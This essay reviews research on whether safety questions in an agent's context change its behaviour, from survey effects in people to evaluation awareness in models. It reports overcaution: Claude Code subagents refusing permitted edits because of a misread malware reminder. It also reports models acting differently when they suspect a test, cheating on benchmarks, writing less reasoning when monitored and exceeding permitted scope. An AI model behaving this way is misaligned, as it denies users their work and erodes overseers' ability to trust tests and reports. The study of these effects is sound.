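One consequence of questioning people is that a survey can appear to predict behaviour well partly because answering it leads them to behave consistently with their answers. Feldman and Lynch called this "self-generated validity". Chandon and colleagues tested it in 2005 on customers of a French online grocer and on American buyers of cars and computers. The comparison group had not been asked about their intentions, so the researchers predicted them statistically. According to MarketingProfs, the correlation between predicted intentions and purchases was 58% greater among people who had taken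 the survey. At the grocer, a one-point difference on the five-point intention scale was associated with a €52.71 difference in profit per customer among those surveyed, compared with €23.95 among those not surveyed.

The same problem could mislead an operator deciding whether to trust an agent's answers to safety questions. If the agent says its next action is within bounds and then stays within bounds, it may have accurately reported what it was going to do anyway, or giving that answer may have influenced what it did.

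Feldman and Lynch's conditions also suggest when an agent's answer should matter most. The answer normally stays available in the agent's context, but it may not always seem informative. A "Yes" about the backups folder might be the most relevant text when the agent considers the next backup file. When it reaches an unrelated folder twenty steps later, the user's original request is probably a better guide.

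### Moral reminders and honesty pledges

The study that seems most relevant to safety reminders turned out to be unreliable. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked students to try to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, then paid them to solve number puzzles. Some students could cheat by overstating how many they had solved. Among these students, those who had tried to recall the Commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had tried to recall books, which suggested that a moral reminder just before a temptation reduces cheating.

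In 2018, Verschuere and colleagues published 25 replications that followed the same preregistered plan. The main analysis covered 19 of them, with 4,674 participants. People who could cheat reported solving an average of 0.11 *more* puzzles after recalling the Ten Commandments, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Honesty pledges have a worse record. In 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty before they start instead of at the end. Their evidence included a field experiment with customers of a car insurer. In 2020, the original team and two other researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect, even in a large preregistered experiment. The next year, the research blog *Data Colada* published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

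Both findings fitted common sense and were easy to apply, which probably helped them spread before anyone had tested them properly. A designer of agents could have cited them as evidence that a reminder before a risky action makes misconduct less likely. Their failure means that a reminder's effect on conduct needs a direct test, however obvious it seems, but it doesn't show that reminders never work. Recalling the Commandments gives people no instruction about puzzles, whereas "delete only files in the folders the user named" is an exact instruction. Dai and Wang's rules for coding agents were similarly specific, and they did change what the agents did.

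### What carries over to a safety check

The human evidence makes it plausible that a safety check changes what an agent does, usually by a few percentage points. That is a small effect on one decision, but an agent may make hundreds of decisions in a run. An operator would need many runs to detect the effect.

An in-context check may have a larger effect than the human average because the agent acts immediately after the question and the action is often easy. Deleting a folder, for example, takes one command, and Wood's review found a larger effect for easy actions. Because people forget surveys, the human evidence doesn't show how long the effect on an agent would last.

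The direction of the effect is harder to predict than its size. Questions tend to increase behaviour that people approve of, so a check might make a well-trained agent more careful. But studies that asked people about risky behaviour, the closest parallel to asking an agent about an unsafe action, have found both increases and decreases in that behaviour.

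## Does a language model's earlier answer move its next one?

Researchers can isolate the effect of an earlier answer better in a model than in a person. They can write the first answer into the conversation themselves, ask a second question, and then repeat the conversation, changing only the first answer to its opposite.

Early work on models mostly borrowed the methods of human survey research. In 2024, studies by Tjuatja and colleagues and by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers are sensitive to question order, wording and option labels. Kang cites a larger study by Rupprecht and colleagues, who ran 334,800 simulated interviews with 18 models and found that almost all of them favoured whichever option came last. These studies don't isolate the effect of a model's first answer, because reversing two questions also changes what the model has read.

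### Changing a single word

Armstrong isolated the effect of the earlier answer in an experiment on 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six yes-or-no questions about each. For chess, the questions were whether it is a sport, a game, an art form, physically demanding, dangerous or mainly a hobby. Armstrong paired each question with every other question about the same thing, in both orders, which made 30 pairs per thing and 3,600 in total.

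Each conversation began with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong then asked the first question, inserted Yes or No as the model's answer, and asked the second question. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that inserted answer, which was a single token, so any difference in the model's second answer had to come from it. Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models (models anyone can download and inspect) with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters.

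The measure of the effect is the coupling, the shift in the second answer when the first switches from No to Yes. It uses log-odds. If a model says Yes with probability p, the odds of Yes are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For a first question A and a second question B,

coupling = log-odds of Yes to B after Yes to A − log-odds of Yes to B after No to A

A coupling is positive if the first answer moves the second in the same direction, and negative if in the opposite direction.

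Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering Yes to the second question after answering No to the first. With a coupling of 1, answering Yes to the first question instead multiplies the odds of a second Yes by e, about 2.72. The odds rise from about 0.053 to 0.143, which is a 12.5% chance. The change in percentage points depends on the starting chance. The same coupling would raise a 50% chance to about 73%, but a 99% chance only to 99.6%. For rare failures, the relative increase matters more than the change in percentage points. If a coupling of 1 held between an agent's safety answer and a deletion it would otherwise make once in a thousand runs, the deletion would happen nearly three times as often.

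Armstrong also reports the average change in the probability of Yes, ignoring direction. It was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and the median over all 22 was 9. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the two smallest models, it was 71 points, and every pair moved together.

These figures are similar in size to the 7- and 8-point shifts in the Clinton and Gore poll, but they measure a different effect. The poll compared people who had already answered another question with people who hadn't. Coupling compares what follows a Yes with what follows a No, and leaves out the case where nobody asked a question. If a permission check made an agent equally cautious after either answer, the coupling would be zero even though the check had changed the agent's behaviour. If the agent nearly always answers Yes, an operator will rarely see the effect of a No.

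### How the first answer reaches the second

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Armstrong recorded the numbers at the answer token after a Yes and after a No, and subtracted one list from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity that Armstrong calls the commitment direction.

The earlier answer can affect the reply only if components called attention heads carry information from it to later tokens. To find the layers where this happens, Armstrong took the No version of a conversation and added the commitment direction at the answer token, one layer at a time. This reproduced the whole effect of a Yes in early layers but generally less of it in deeper layers, because later tokens had already received information from the original No. In the Qwen models, most of this transfer began between 35% and 65% of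 the way through the layers. In the other families, it began earlier and was more gradual.

The commitment directions for different questions share a large component. Armstrong averaged them into one direction per model, then removed it by fixing the model's activity along that direction at a typical value throughout the layers where the reading takes place. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, including when Armstrong sorted the pairs by the model's confidence. Removing a random direction left at least 75% in the 19 models where Armstrong tried it. This is strong evidence that the effect runs mainly through one direction, which the model uses for questions on topics as different as chess and politicians.

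Removing the direction to stop an agent's answers from influencing its later behaviour has side effects. In Gemma-2-27B, it made the model about 15 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Leaving the first token of the conversation untouched limited the increase in perplexity to 10% in that model and to 1.3% or less in the other 18 instruction-tuned models. Even then, Qwen3-4B kept the same answer to only 66% of questions asked on their own, and Qwen3-1.7B to only 60%. The direction seems to carry part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, as well as information about its earlier answers. Armstrong advises against deploying the method without testing it on the intended task. An operator who uses a model through a company's API couldn't apply it, and an agent often needs to stay consistent with its earlier decisions.

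### Pulling together and pushing apart

In 15 of the 22 models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so a Yes to the first question usually made a Yes to the second less likely. Some of this is sensible, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But the content of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because every model got the same questions and the share of pairs with a positive coupling ranged from 12% to 100%.

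Training partly explains how a model's earlier answer affects its next one. Armstrong compared three base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Pairs moving together, base | Pairs moving together, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 48% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 44% |

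Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later instruction-tuned release of Qwen3 4B, had the lowest share, at 12%. With only three base models, it is hard to say how general the change is, but it goes in the same direction each time.

To find out why a first answer makes a Yes to the second question more likely in some cases and less likely in others, Armstrong shifted each model's activity by a fixed amount along the shared direction and recorded how the second answer changed. This change predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20 models tested. The strength of the first answer's own effect along the shared direction was a much weaker predictor. The first answer therefore affects the model's activity in a similar way whatever the question, and the second question mostly determines whether that effect makes a Yes more or less likely. Instruction tuning increased the share of questions for which the shift had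 the reverse effect.

The system prompt can also change the direction of the effect. When Armstrong replaced the survey prompt with one that told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 it was a helpful assistant, the share of pairs that moved together rose from 12% to 81%, with the same questions and inserted answers. This may be unusual. Armstrong compared the attention heads that read the answer under the two prompts in six models, and in the other five the heads were largely the same. But a developer who measures the effect of a safety answer under a test prompt and deploys the agent under a different one could get the direction wrong. The answer "Yes, this is within bounds" might make another deletion less likely in the test and more likely in use.

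### When the model is almost certain

Kang tested whether the same release of Qwen3 gives answers that satisfy the QQ equality, as people's answers usually do. The equality holds when the chance of answering yes to one question and no to the other is the same whichever question comes first. Kang used 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from real surveys. For each pair, Kang read off the model's probability of each answer to the first question, then inserted each answer in turn and measured the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying these by the probability of the first answer gives the probability of every combination of answers without sampling.

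The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, but this is weak evidence about how the model forms its answers, because the model was nearly certain of most of them. Kang counted a pair as saturated if the model gave one option a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. When the model was asked to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll, 7 of the 8 pairs tested were still saturated.

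When 60% of survey respondents call Al Gore honest, the figure reflects disagreement among respondents, and question order can shift it by a few points. A model that is 99.9% sure of its answer behaves more like a single respondent with a firm opinion, so changing the order either has no visible effect or flips the answer completely. Trivial changes to the format can have the same effect. Kang labelled the answer options A and B for 13 of the pairs, and swapping the labels changed whether the equality held for four of them. For one pair from a 1997 survey, reversing the questions changed the probability of mixed answers by 56 points under one labelling and by 92 points in the opposite direction under the other. Because the two changes partly cancel, their average is only 18 points.

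Saturation was common in Armstrong's experiment too. For about two thirds of the test pairs in the instruction-tuned models, the model was at least 99% sure of its answer to the second question when that question was asked alone. In such cases, the log-odds can shift a lot without changing the answer. If agents are as sure about most of their routine actions, an answer to a safety check might leave nearly every step unchanged but reverse a few. An operator who checked only a handful of steps would probably miss the reversals.

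### Sticking to an answer

Armstrong and Kang both asked a second question that differed from the first. Models behave more predictably when asked to reconsider the *same* question. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and then gave a final answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

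The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. It then changed its mind 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Anchoring, in which any earlier answer draws the next one towards it, whoever gave it, therefore doesn't explain the effect. Simple copying doesn't explain it either. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, and the model abandoned that answer 74.5% of the time. So a visible answer seems to matter most when it appears to be the model's own and the model can't easily tell that it is wrong. The question about the backups folder could be such a case, because the context may not show whether the user meant to include that folder.

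Gemma and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to disagreement. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer and another model's advice contradicted it, Gemma's confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified, and it changed its answer 85% of the time. Showing Gemma its first answer lowered that rate to 39%.

A similar asymmetry appears in a task closer to a safety check. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation covered large purchases, and suppliers with environmental certification cost nearly twice as much as those without. After the model recommended a supplier, an employee asked it to double-check. Models that had recommended a certified supplier kept that choice 80% to 100% of the time, while those that had recommended an uncertified one often switched. Models that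 were only defending their first answer should have kept both kinds of choice equally often.

The comparison can't isolate the first answer's influence, because the models chose their own first answers. The ones that picked a certified supplier may have had a stronger tendency to follow the rule from the start. One model, GLM 4.7 Flash, showed the reverse pattern, dropping its compliant choices and keeping the others. The results for the other models are mildly reassuring, because an agent that has wrongly answered Yes to a permission question may correct itself after a neutral second look, at least when the rule is still in the context.

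### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

A one-word answer gives a model very little to build on. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a full essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated topic, and then rate Putin's leadership on four seven-point scales. Before the ratings, they told it to disregard the essay and rely on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world.

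GPT-4o rated Putin much more favourably after writing a positive essay about him, and much less favourably after writing a negative one. In a second experiment with 900 runs, the researchers told the model in half of the runs that it could freely choose which essay to write, but hinted that one kind would be more useful. The gap in ratings between the positive and negative groups was 3.2 standard deviations when they ordered the essay and 4.2 when they offered a choice. People's attitudes also shift more after writing such an essay if they feel they chose freely, which psychologists usually explain by cognitive dissonance. Lehr and colleagues argue that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of a self.

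The effect is less remarkable than it sounds, because one model's answers vary much less across repeated runs than answers vary across people. A modest shift on a seven-point scale can therefore amount to several standard deviations.

Researchers also dispute the explanation. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first experiment in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, but in some runs they supplied the essay in the user's message instead of having the model write it. They found that the ratings still followed the essay, and concluded that GPT-4o was responding to the text in its context, regardless of who had written it. Lehr and colleagues responded in their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had not claimed the model is sentient, and that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

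Cummins and colleagues are right that the basic shift can be explained without assuming the model has a self. But they repeated only the first experiment, so they didn't test whether offering a choice makes a difference. That difference could still have a mundane cause, since the offer adds text to the prompt, and small changes in a prompt can have large effects. The model might also be reproducing a pattern it has read about. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models faced a version of the Asch experiment, in which people often go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. None of the models conformed before the researchers named the experiment. Once it was named, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, began to state the correct answer but then give the group's answer instead, while two Llama models still didn't conform. The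 offer of a free choice is a standard part of dissonance experiments, so GPT-4o could have recognised the experiment without anyone naming the theory.

The essays had the same basic effect whoever wrote them, but the effect of the latitude answers depended on who gave them. This is most likely because an essay gives the model arguments and a tone to continue, while the letter "b" matters only as a record of the model's own judgement. If so, a check that asks an agent to explain why its next action is allowed could have more influence than one that asks for a Yes or No, because the explanation also stays in the context. It would also matter less whether the agent or the harness wrote the explanation.

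### From answers to actions

Most of these experiments measured what a model says after it has given an earlier answer. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers are a poor guide to what an agent does. They criticize the common practice of describing a situation to a model, asking what it would do, and treating the reply as evidence of how safe it is.

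They give the example of a model that learns, from a short description, that a retrained version is about to replace it and that it could secretly copy itself to avoid this. The model then has to say whether it would copy itself. An agent might instead see a stream of lunch plans, company documents and file listings, without that question, and with the news of the replacement in one cheerful email. It would have to notice that the email mattered, and it could do anything its tools allowed instead of picking one of two options. It would also see the result of each action before taking the next, and its harness might prompt it to plan or give it a memory.

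Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite some evidence for their view. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models acting as agents often carry out harmful requests that they usually refuse in a chat. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open.

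Their argument counts against applying Armstrong's numbers to agents. We can't infer much about the link between a permission answer and a command that deletes files from a coupling of 1 between two questions about chess. But their argument doesn't show that an agent's answers have no effect on its actions. On a questionnaire, a model predicts what it would do in a situation it isn't in. At step 12, the agent is already in the situation, with the real folders listed in its context, and its answer becomes part of what it reads before it acts. The answer could be a bad prediction and still change what the agent does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mention research in which models made more mistakes when their earlier responses contained errors, so earlier output can affect how well a model works as well as its answers.

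The evidence from agents themselves is thin. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared agents given a prompt to commit to a strategy, agents given filler text of the same length, and agents given neither. Behaviour varied less from run to run after the commitment prompt than after the filler. But the difference between the commitment prompt and no added text was no longer statistically significant after correction, and there was no sign that commitment made the agents more accurate. The filler also made the agents' internal states more alike across runs, and accounted for most of the increase in similarity after the commitment prompt. Without the filler condition, researchers could easily have attributed the effect of extra text to commitment. The prompt also told the agents to commit, which is different from an agent being influenced by its own earlier answer.

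Armstrong's experiment has the cleanest design of these, but its setup is very different from a working agent's. The models gave one-word opinions and had no tools, and any that could reason before answering had that ability switched off. None was a frontier model. Reasoning at length could lead a model to disregard an earlier answer as irrelevant or to use it as a premise.

Armstrong also wrote the first answers instead of letting the models produce them. This made the comparison fair, but it meant that some conversations contained an answer the model would almost never have given. In a real run, the agent's Yes comes from the same context that will shape its next action, and it usually agrees with what the agent was already likely to do. That agreement could make the Yes less influential, because it adds little new information, or more influential, because less in the context conflicts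 with it.

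## Does being asked change a model, apart from its answer?

When the harness asks the file-clearing agent whether its next deletion stays within what the user allowed, the agent's Yes or No can influence later steps. Whatever the answer, the question itself could also shift the model's internal activity or suggest to the agent that someone is testing or watching it. Armstrong's coupling measure would miss both of these effects.

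### Reading a model before and after a question

Martorell and Bianchi asked whether a model's numerical ratings of its own state describe anything inside the model. They studied eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a human user. The topics ranged from baking sourdough to a rough performance review.

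Martorell and Bianchi tracked the models' states with linear probes. A linear probe is a direction in a model's internal activity that separates two kinds of text. For the happiness probe, each model answered 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under instructions to be sad and once under instructions to be happy. The probe's direction is the difference between the model's average activity in the two sets of answers, adjusted for how much each component varies. The model's happiness score at any token is how far its activity points in that direction. The researchers built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity, and take no position on whether models feel anything.

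The probes seem to measure something real. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along a probe's direction, a separate judge model identified which way they had pushed from the replies alone, with a median accuracy of 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

At every turn, the researchers made a copy of the conversation so far and added a question such as how happy the model was right now, from 0 to 9. They compared three readings of each probe:

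- **Prior** is the average score over the reply that the model had just written, before any question.
- **Post** is the score at the token where the model starts its answer to the question.
- **Next** is the score at the token where the model starts its next reply in the original conversation, in which nobody asked the question.

Post and Next come from the same position in a message, and only the user message before them differs. The effect of the question is therefore

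displacement = (mean Post − mean Next) / standard deviation of Next

The median shift, regardless of direction, was 3.1 standard deviations. If ordinary readings followed a bell curve, only about one in a thousand would lie that far from the average in a given direction.

The question about feelings and the bland one about length moved the scores equally far, and both removed most of what made one conversation's score differ from another's. In the original conversations, the scores at the start of two consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between Post and Next was only 0.12 after the question about feelings and 0.15 after the question about length.

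The question's wording still made some difference to the model's state. A model's rating of its happiness or focus was more closely related to the probe reading taken after the question asking for that rating than to the reading taken after the question about length.

### Why the shift may not last

The study can't show whether the shift lasts, because the researchers discarded each question and no later turn contained one. Despite its name, "Next" is not a reading taken one turn after the question.

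A question can affect a language model's later replies only while it stays in the context, because nothing outside the context carries over from one reply to the next. To measure that effect, someone would have to leave the question and answer in the conversation and compare the model's next reply with the one it gives without them. By step 40 of a task, a question asked at step 12 may be a single line among thousands of lines of file listings.

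The format of the questions could also, by itself, explain much of the shift. All the questions used one template, which told the model to output a single number and nothing else. Preparing to write one digit is quite different from preparing to give advice on sourdough. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the Post reading may mix the model's state with the rating it is about to give. Asking for a bare number on an unrelated matter, such as the number of sides of a hexagon, would help separate the two.

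The study also didn't measure whether the shift changed anything the models did. The models had no tools and answered without reasoning first, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. The shift was slightly smaller in larger models, falling by 0.28 standard deviations for each doubling of parameters in the Llama models and 0.11 in the Gemma models. It could be smaller still in the much larger models that power today's agents, but seven models are too few to extrapolate from confidently.

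The result for the bland question matters most for safety checks, because an agent that behaves differently after a question about permission may do so for reasons unrelated to permission.

### When people know they are being studied

A safety question might also signal to a model that it is being observed. The usual human comparison is the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is observing them. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, ask whether language models show something similar.

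The "demand characteristics" of an experiment may be a better comparison. The psychologist Martin Orne described these in 1962 as the cues from which participants work out what the researcher is looking for. Participants often then try to behave as they think the researcher wants. An agent could similarly infer from a safety question that somebody is watching, and what they are watching for. "Does your next action stay within what the user allowed?", for example, makes it fairly clear that the concern is actions the user didn't allow.

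People may behave well when observed because they fear embarrassment or want to please. Training could produce similar behaviour in a model, so we don't need to assume it has either motive. Developers reward models for doing well on tasks that graders check, so a model could learn to act differently when its context resembles such a task.

### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. The most direct evidence is a model's own remark that it suspects a test. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it suspected a test and would prefer them to be honest about it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and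 DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had shown almost no evaluation awareness a few months earlier.

Developers count such remarks by having another model search the written reasoning. OpenAI did this for its September 2026 system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) on GPT-6 Astra. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra write a new last turn using simulated tools. The model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original conversations, which came from several models doing real work, the rate was 0.76%.

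Stated awareness of being tested was far more common in tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Counting remarks misses any recognition that a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research warns that reasoning about tests and oversight may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning as training continues.

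In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models directly whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, and the models were often right. This method measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked. An agent clearing a disk may never consider whether it is being tested unless something prompts it to, and a safety question might do that.

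Probes can detect signs of test recognition without anyone questioning the model. Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair differed only in the website or organisation they named, which was plausible in one and obviously invented in the other, such as an address containing the word "mockplatform". Neither was described as a test. Three open-weight reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, responded to the requests, and a judge model marked the passages in their reasoning that suggested a test. A probe distinguished the models' internal activity during those passages from activity during ordinary reasoning with 93% to 95% accuracy.

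Realistic wording didn't prevent suspicion. In one of the models, QwQ, 43% of the suspicious passages came from requests that named plausible websites or organisations.

### Raising and suppressing suspicion

A model could notice a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether noticing has an effect, researchers have to vary the model's suspicion while keeping the task the same. Abdelnabi and Salem used their probe to edit each model's weights, strengthening or weakening the internal activity linked to suspicion. On 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, these edits could reduce the share of QwQ's responses that showed evaluation awareness from 22.9% to zero, or raise it to 54.7%.

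They then gave the models 150 pairs of harmful requests that a model could carry out with a single tool call, such as forging an academic transcript. One request in each pair named a real university and the other an invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the requests.

| Model and request | Unedited | Suspicion suppressed | Suspicion raised |
|---|---|---|---|
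| QwQ, real name | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| QwQ, invented name | 70% | 53% | 85% |
| Qwen3, real name | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3, invented name | 38% | 68% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen, real name | 12% | 9% | 28% |
| Distill-Qwen, invented name | 21% | 15% | 40% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen took more harmful actions when they were more suspicious, perhaps because a model that treats a request as an exercise also treats the harm as imaginary. In Qwen3, suppressing suspicion roughly doubled harmful actions, so suspicion had apparently been holding them back, but raising it made little difference. Although all three models come from the same family and are the same size, the effect on one was not a reliable guide to the effect on another.

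The edit may have changed more than the models' suspicion that they were being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem found that this suspicion often appears alongside the idea that the scenario isn't real, sometimes in the same sentence, and their edit changed both. The two ideas could easily have opposite effects on behaviour. The researchers also found no significant change in how often the models carried out harmful requests on HarmBench or in their original set, where the models mostly wrote long answers and a judge model decided whether they had complied. Clear effects appeared only when compliance meant making a tool call, which is closer to what agents do.

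The study also shows why it isn't enough to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Before any editing, only 16% of QwQ's suspicious passages came from runs that carried out the harmful request, compared with 39% of its ordinary passages. Suspicion seemed to make QwQ less likely to comply, but raising it later made QwQ more compliant. Abdelnabi and Salem think the requests that aroused no suspicion were less harmful, so the model was more willing to carry them out.

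Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, discussed in *Beyond Black-Box Testing* (pytholic, 2026), describes a similar intervention on a more capable model. Researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved moderately more. It misbehaved more often than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random changes had much smaller effects, so the increase probably didn't come merely from disturbing the model. In this case, recognizing tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

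OpenAI made a weaker comparison for GPT-6 Astra. In the simulated coding tasks, the model took 53% fewer seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting stored data without approval, than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. The improvement therefore isn't explained by tasks in which a model said it suspected a test, but suspicion that the models didn't mention could still explain it.

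OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the account of its November 2026 system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz expects future versions to suspect a test all the time unless OpenAI changes course. The increase doesn't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test, and the experiments on other models give no reason to assume that suspicion would change its behavior in any particular direction.

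### Telling an agent about the test

An operator can add a sentence to a model's context through an ordinary harness, but can't edit the model's suspicion that way. A few experiments have added such sentences.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long test tasks with their decisions in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what you would expect if agents behaved well only when tested. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

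Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the purpose of the test changed their success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. This looks more like Orne's demand characteristics than the Hawthorne effect, because the agents responded to the test's apparent purpose rather than to being tested.

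A safety question is more like the statement of purpose than the bare announcement. If the file-clearing agent reads a question about permission, it may infer that permission matters and check the user's request more carefully. But it could also mistake the question for a test of whether it will refuse, and over-refuse by abandoning a deletion the user plainly wanted.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a single sentence, in a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The task tempted agents to cheat by taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence, and in 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

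This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing a test has no effect. But the added sentence says that the benchmark measures behaviour, which nearly gives away the benchmark's purpose. The models also differ, which may matter because Fable 5.1 responded strongly to a sentence that had barely affected its predecessor. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers a single task, and peralice chose the sentence because it had seemed the most revealing of several changes tried on earlier models.

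Fable 5.2 had not stopped cheating in general, since it exploited an accidental flaw in a coding task that was not designed as a trap.

Telling a model that it is monitored can also change its behavior. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor reads its reasoning could lead the model to write less reasoning.

### Would a routine check have the same effect?

Models notice many tests, and some behave differently when they do. These studies don't show that a routine question at step 12 makes an agent suspect a test, because their cues were invented web addresses, planted temptations and sentences that openly mentioned a benchmark. A permission question in a real coding session comes with real files and a real user's request, which are evidence against a test. The agent may also have seen so many similar questions in training that it doesn't treat another one as a sign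 of a test. However, safety tests tend to be about whether an action is allowed, so a permission question could still raise suspicion.

To establish the link, researchers would have to show that the check raises evaluation awareness more than a neutral question in the same place does, and that this rise accounts for the change in behaviour. None of these studies does so. The studies by Hsu and Arnesen and by peralice come closest, but they varied statements about a test, not an ordinary safety question that an agent answers while working.

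Even a large change in behaviour after a check wouldn't prove that the agent suspected anything, because the text of the check also gives it information. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500. The simplest explanation is that the model mostly followed a clearer rule. A question about what the user allowed could have a similar effect by reminding the agent of a limit.

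It also matters whether a check suggests to the agent that it is being tested or only that it is being monitored. An agent that infers during a real run that its operator is monitoring it is right, and this needn't make tests misleading if the operator keeps the same checks in testing and in use. But if an agent thinks it is in a test while it deletes somebody's real backups, the mistake could be serious. OpenAI's system card mentions earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, and then took actions outside their permitted scope.

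## What has happened when safety text was put in agents' contexts?

Companies have been adding safety text to agents' contexts for years, and some of it has not worked as intended. The public evidence consists of a few user complaints, some unusually frank engineering notes from Anthropic, and a handful of controlled experiments.

### The malware reminder in Claude Code

Claude Code's harness used to attach a reminder to every file the agent read. The reminder told the model to consider whether the file was malware (software written to cause damage or steal data) and restricted what the model could do with the code. The restriction was presumably meant only for malware, but the wording could be read as applying to any file. In the Hacker News forum thread *Regression*, one user says that their agent spent time and money analysing files, concluded that they were harmless, and then quit because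 it still took the reminder to mean that it must not write or add to any code. The user says Anthropic charged for the session. They couldn't simply delete the reminder because they were using Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic supplies the harness.

GitHub issue 49363, a user report from April 2026, describes the same problem. According to the blogger rentierdigital, the user had five subagents (agents that a main agent starts to do parts of its work) working in parallel on one code change. Two finished, and three refused to make the edits. When the main agent asked one of those three why it had stopped, it replied, "Harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions in my operational rules."

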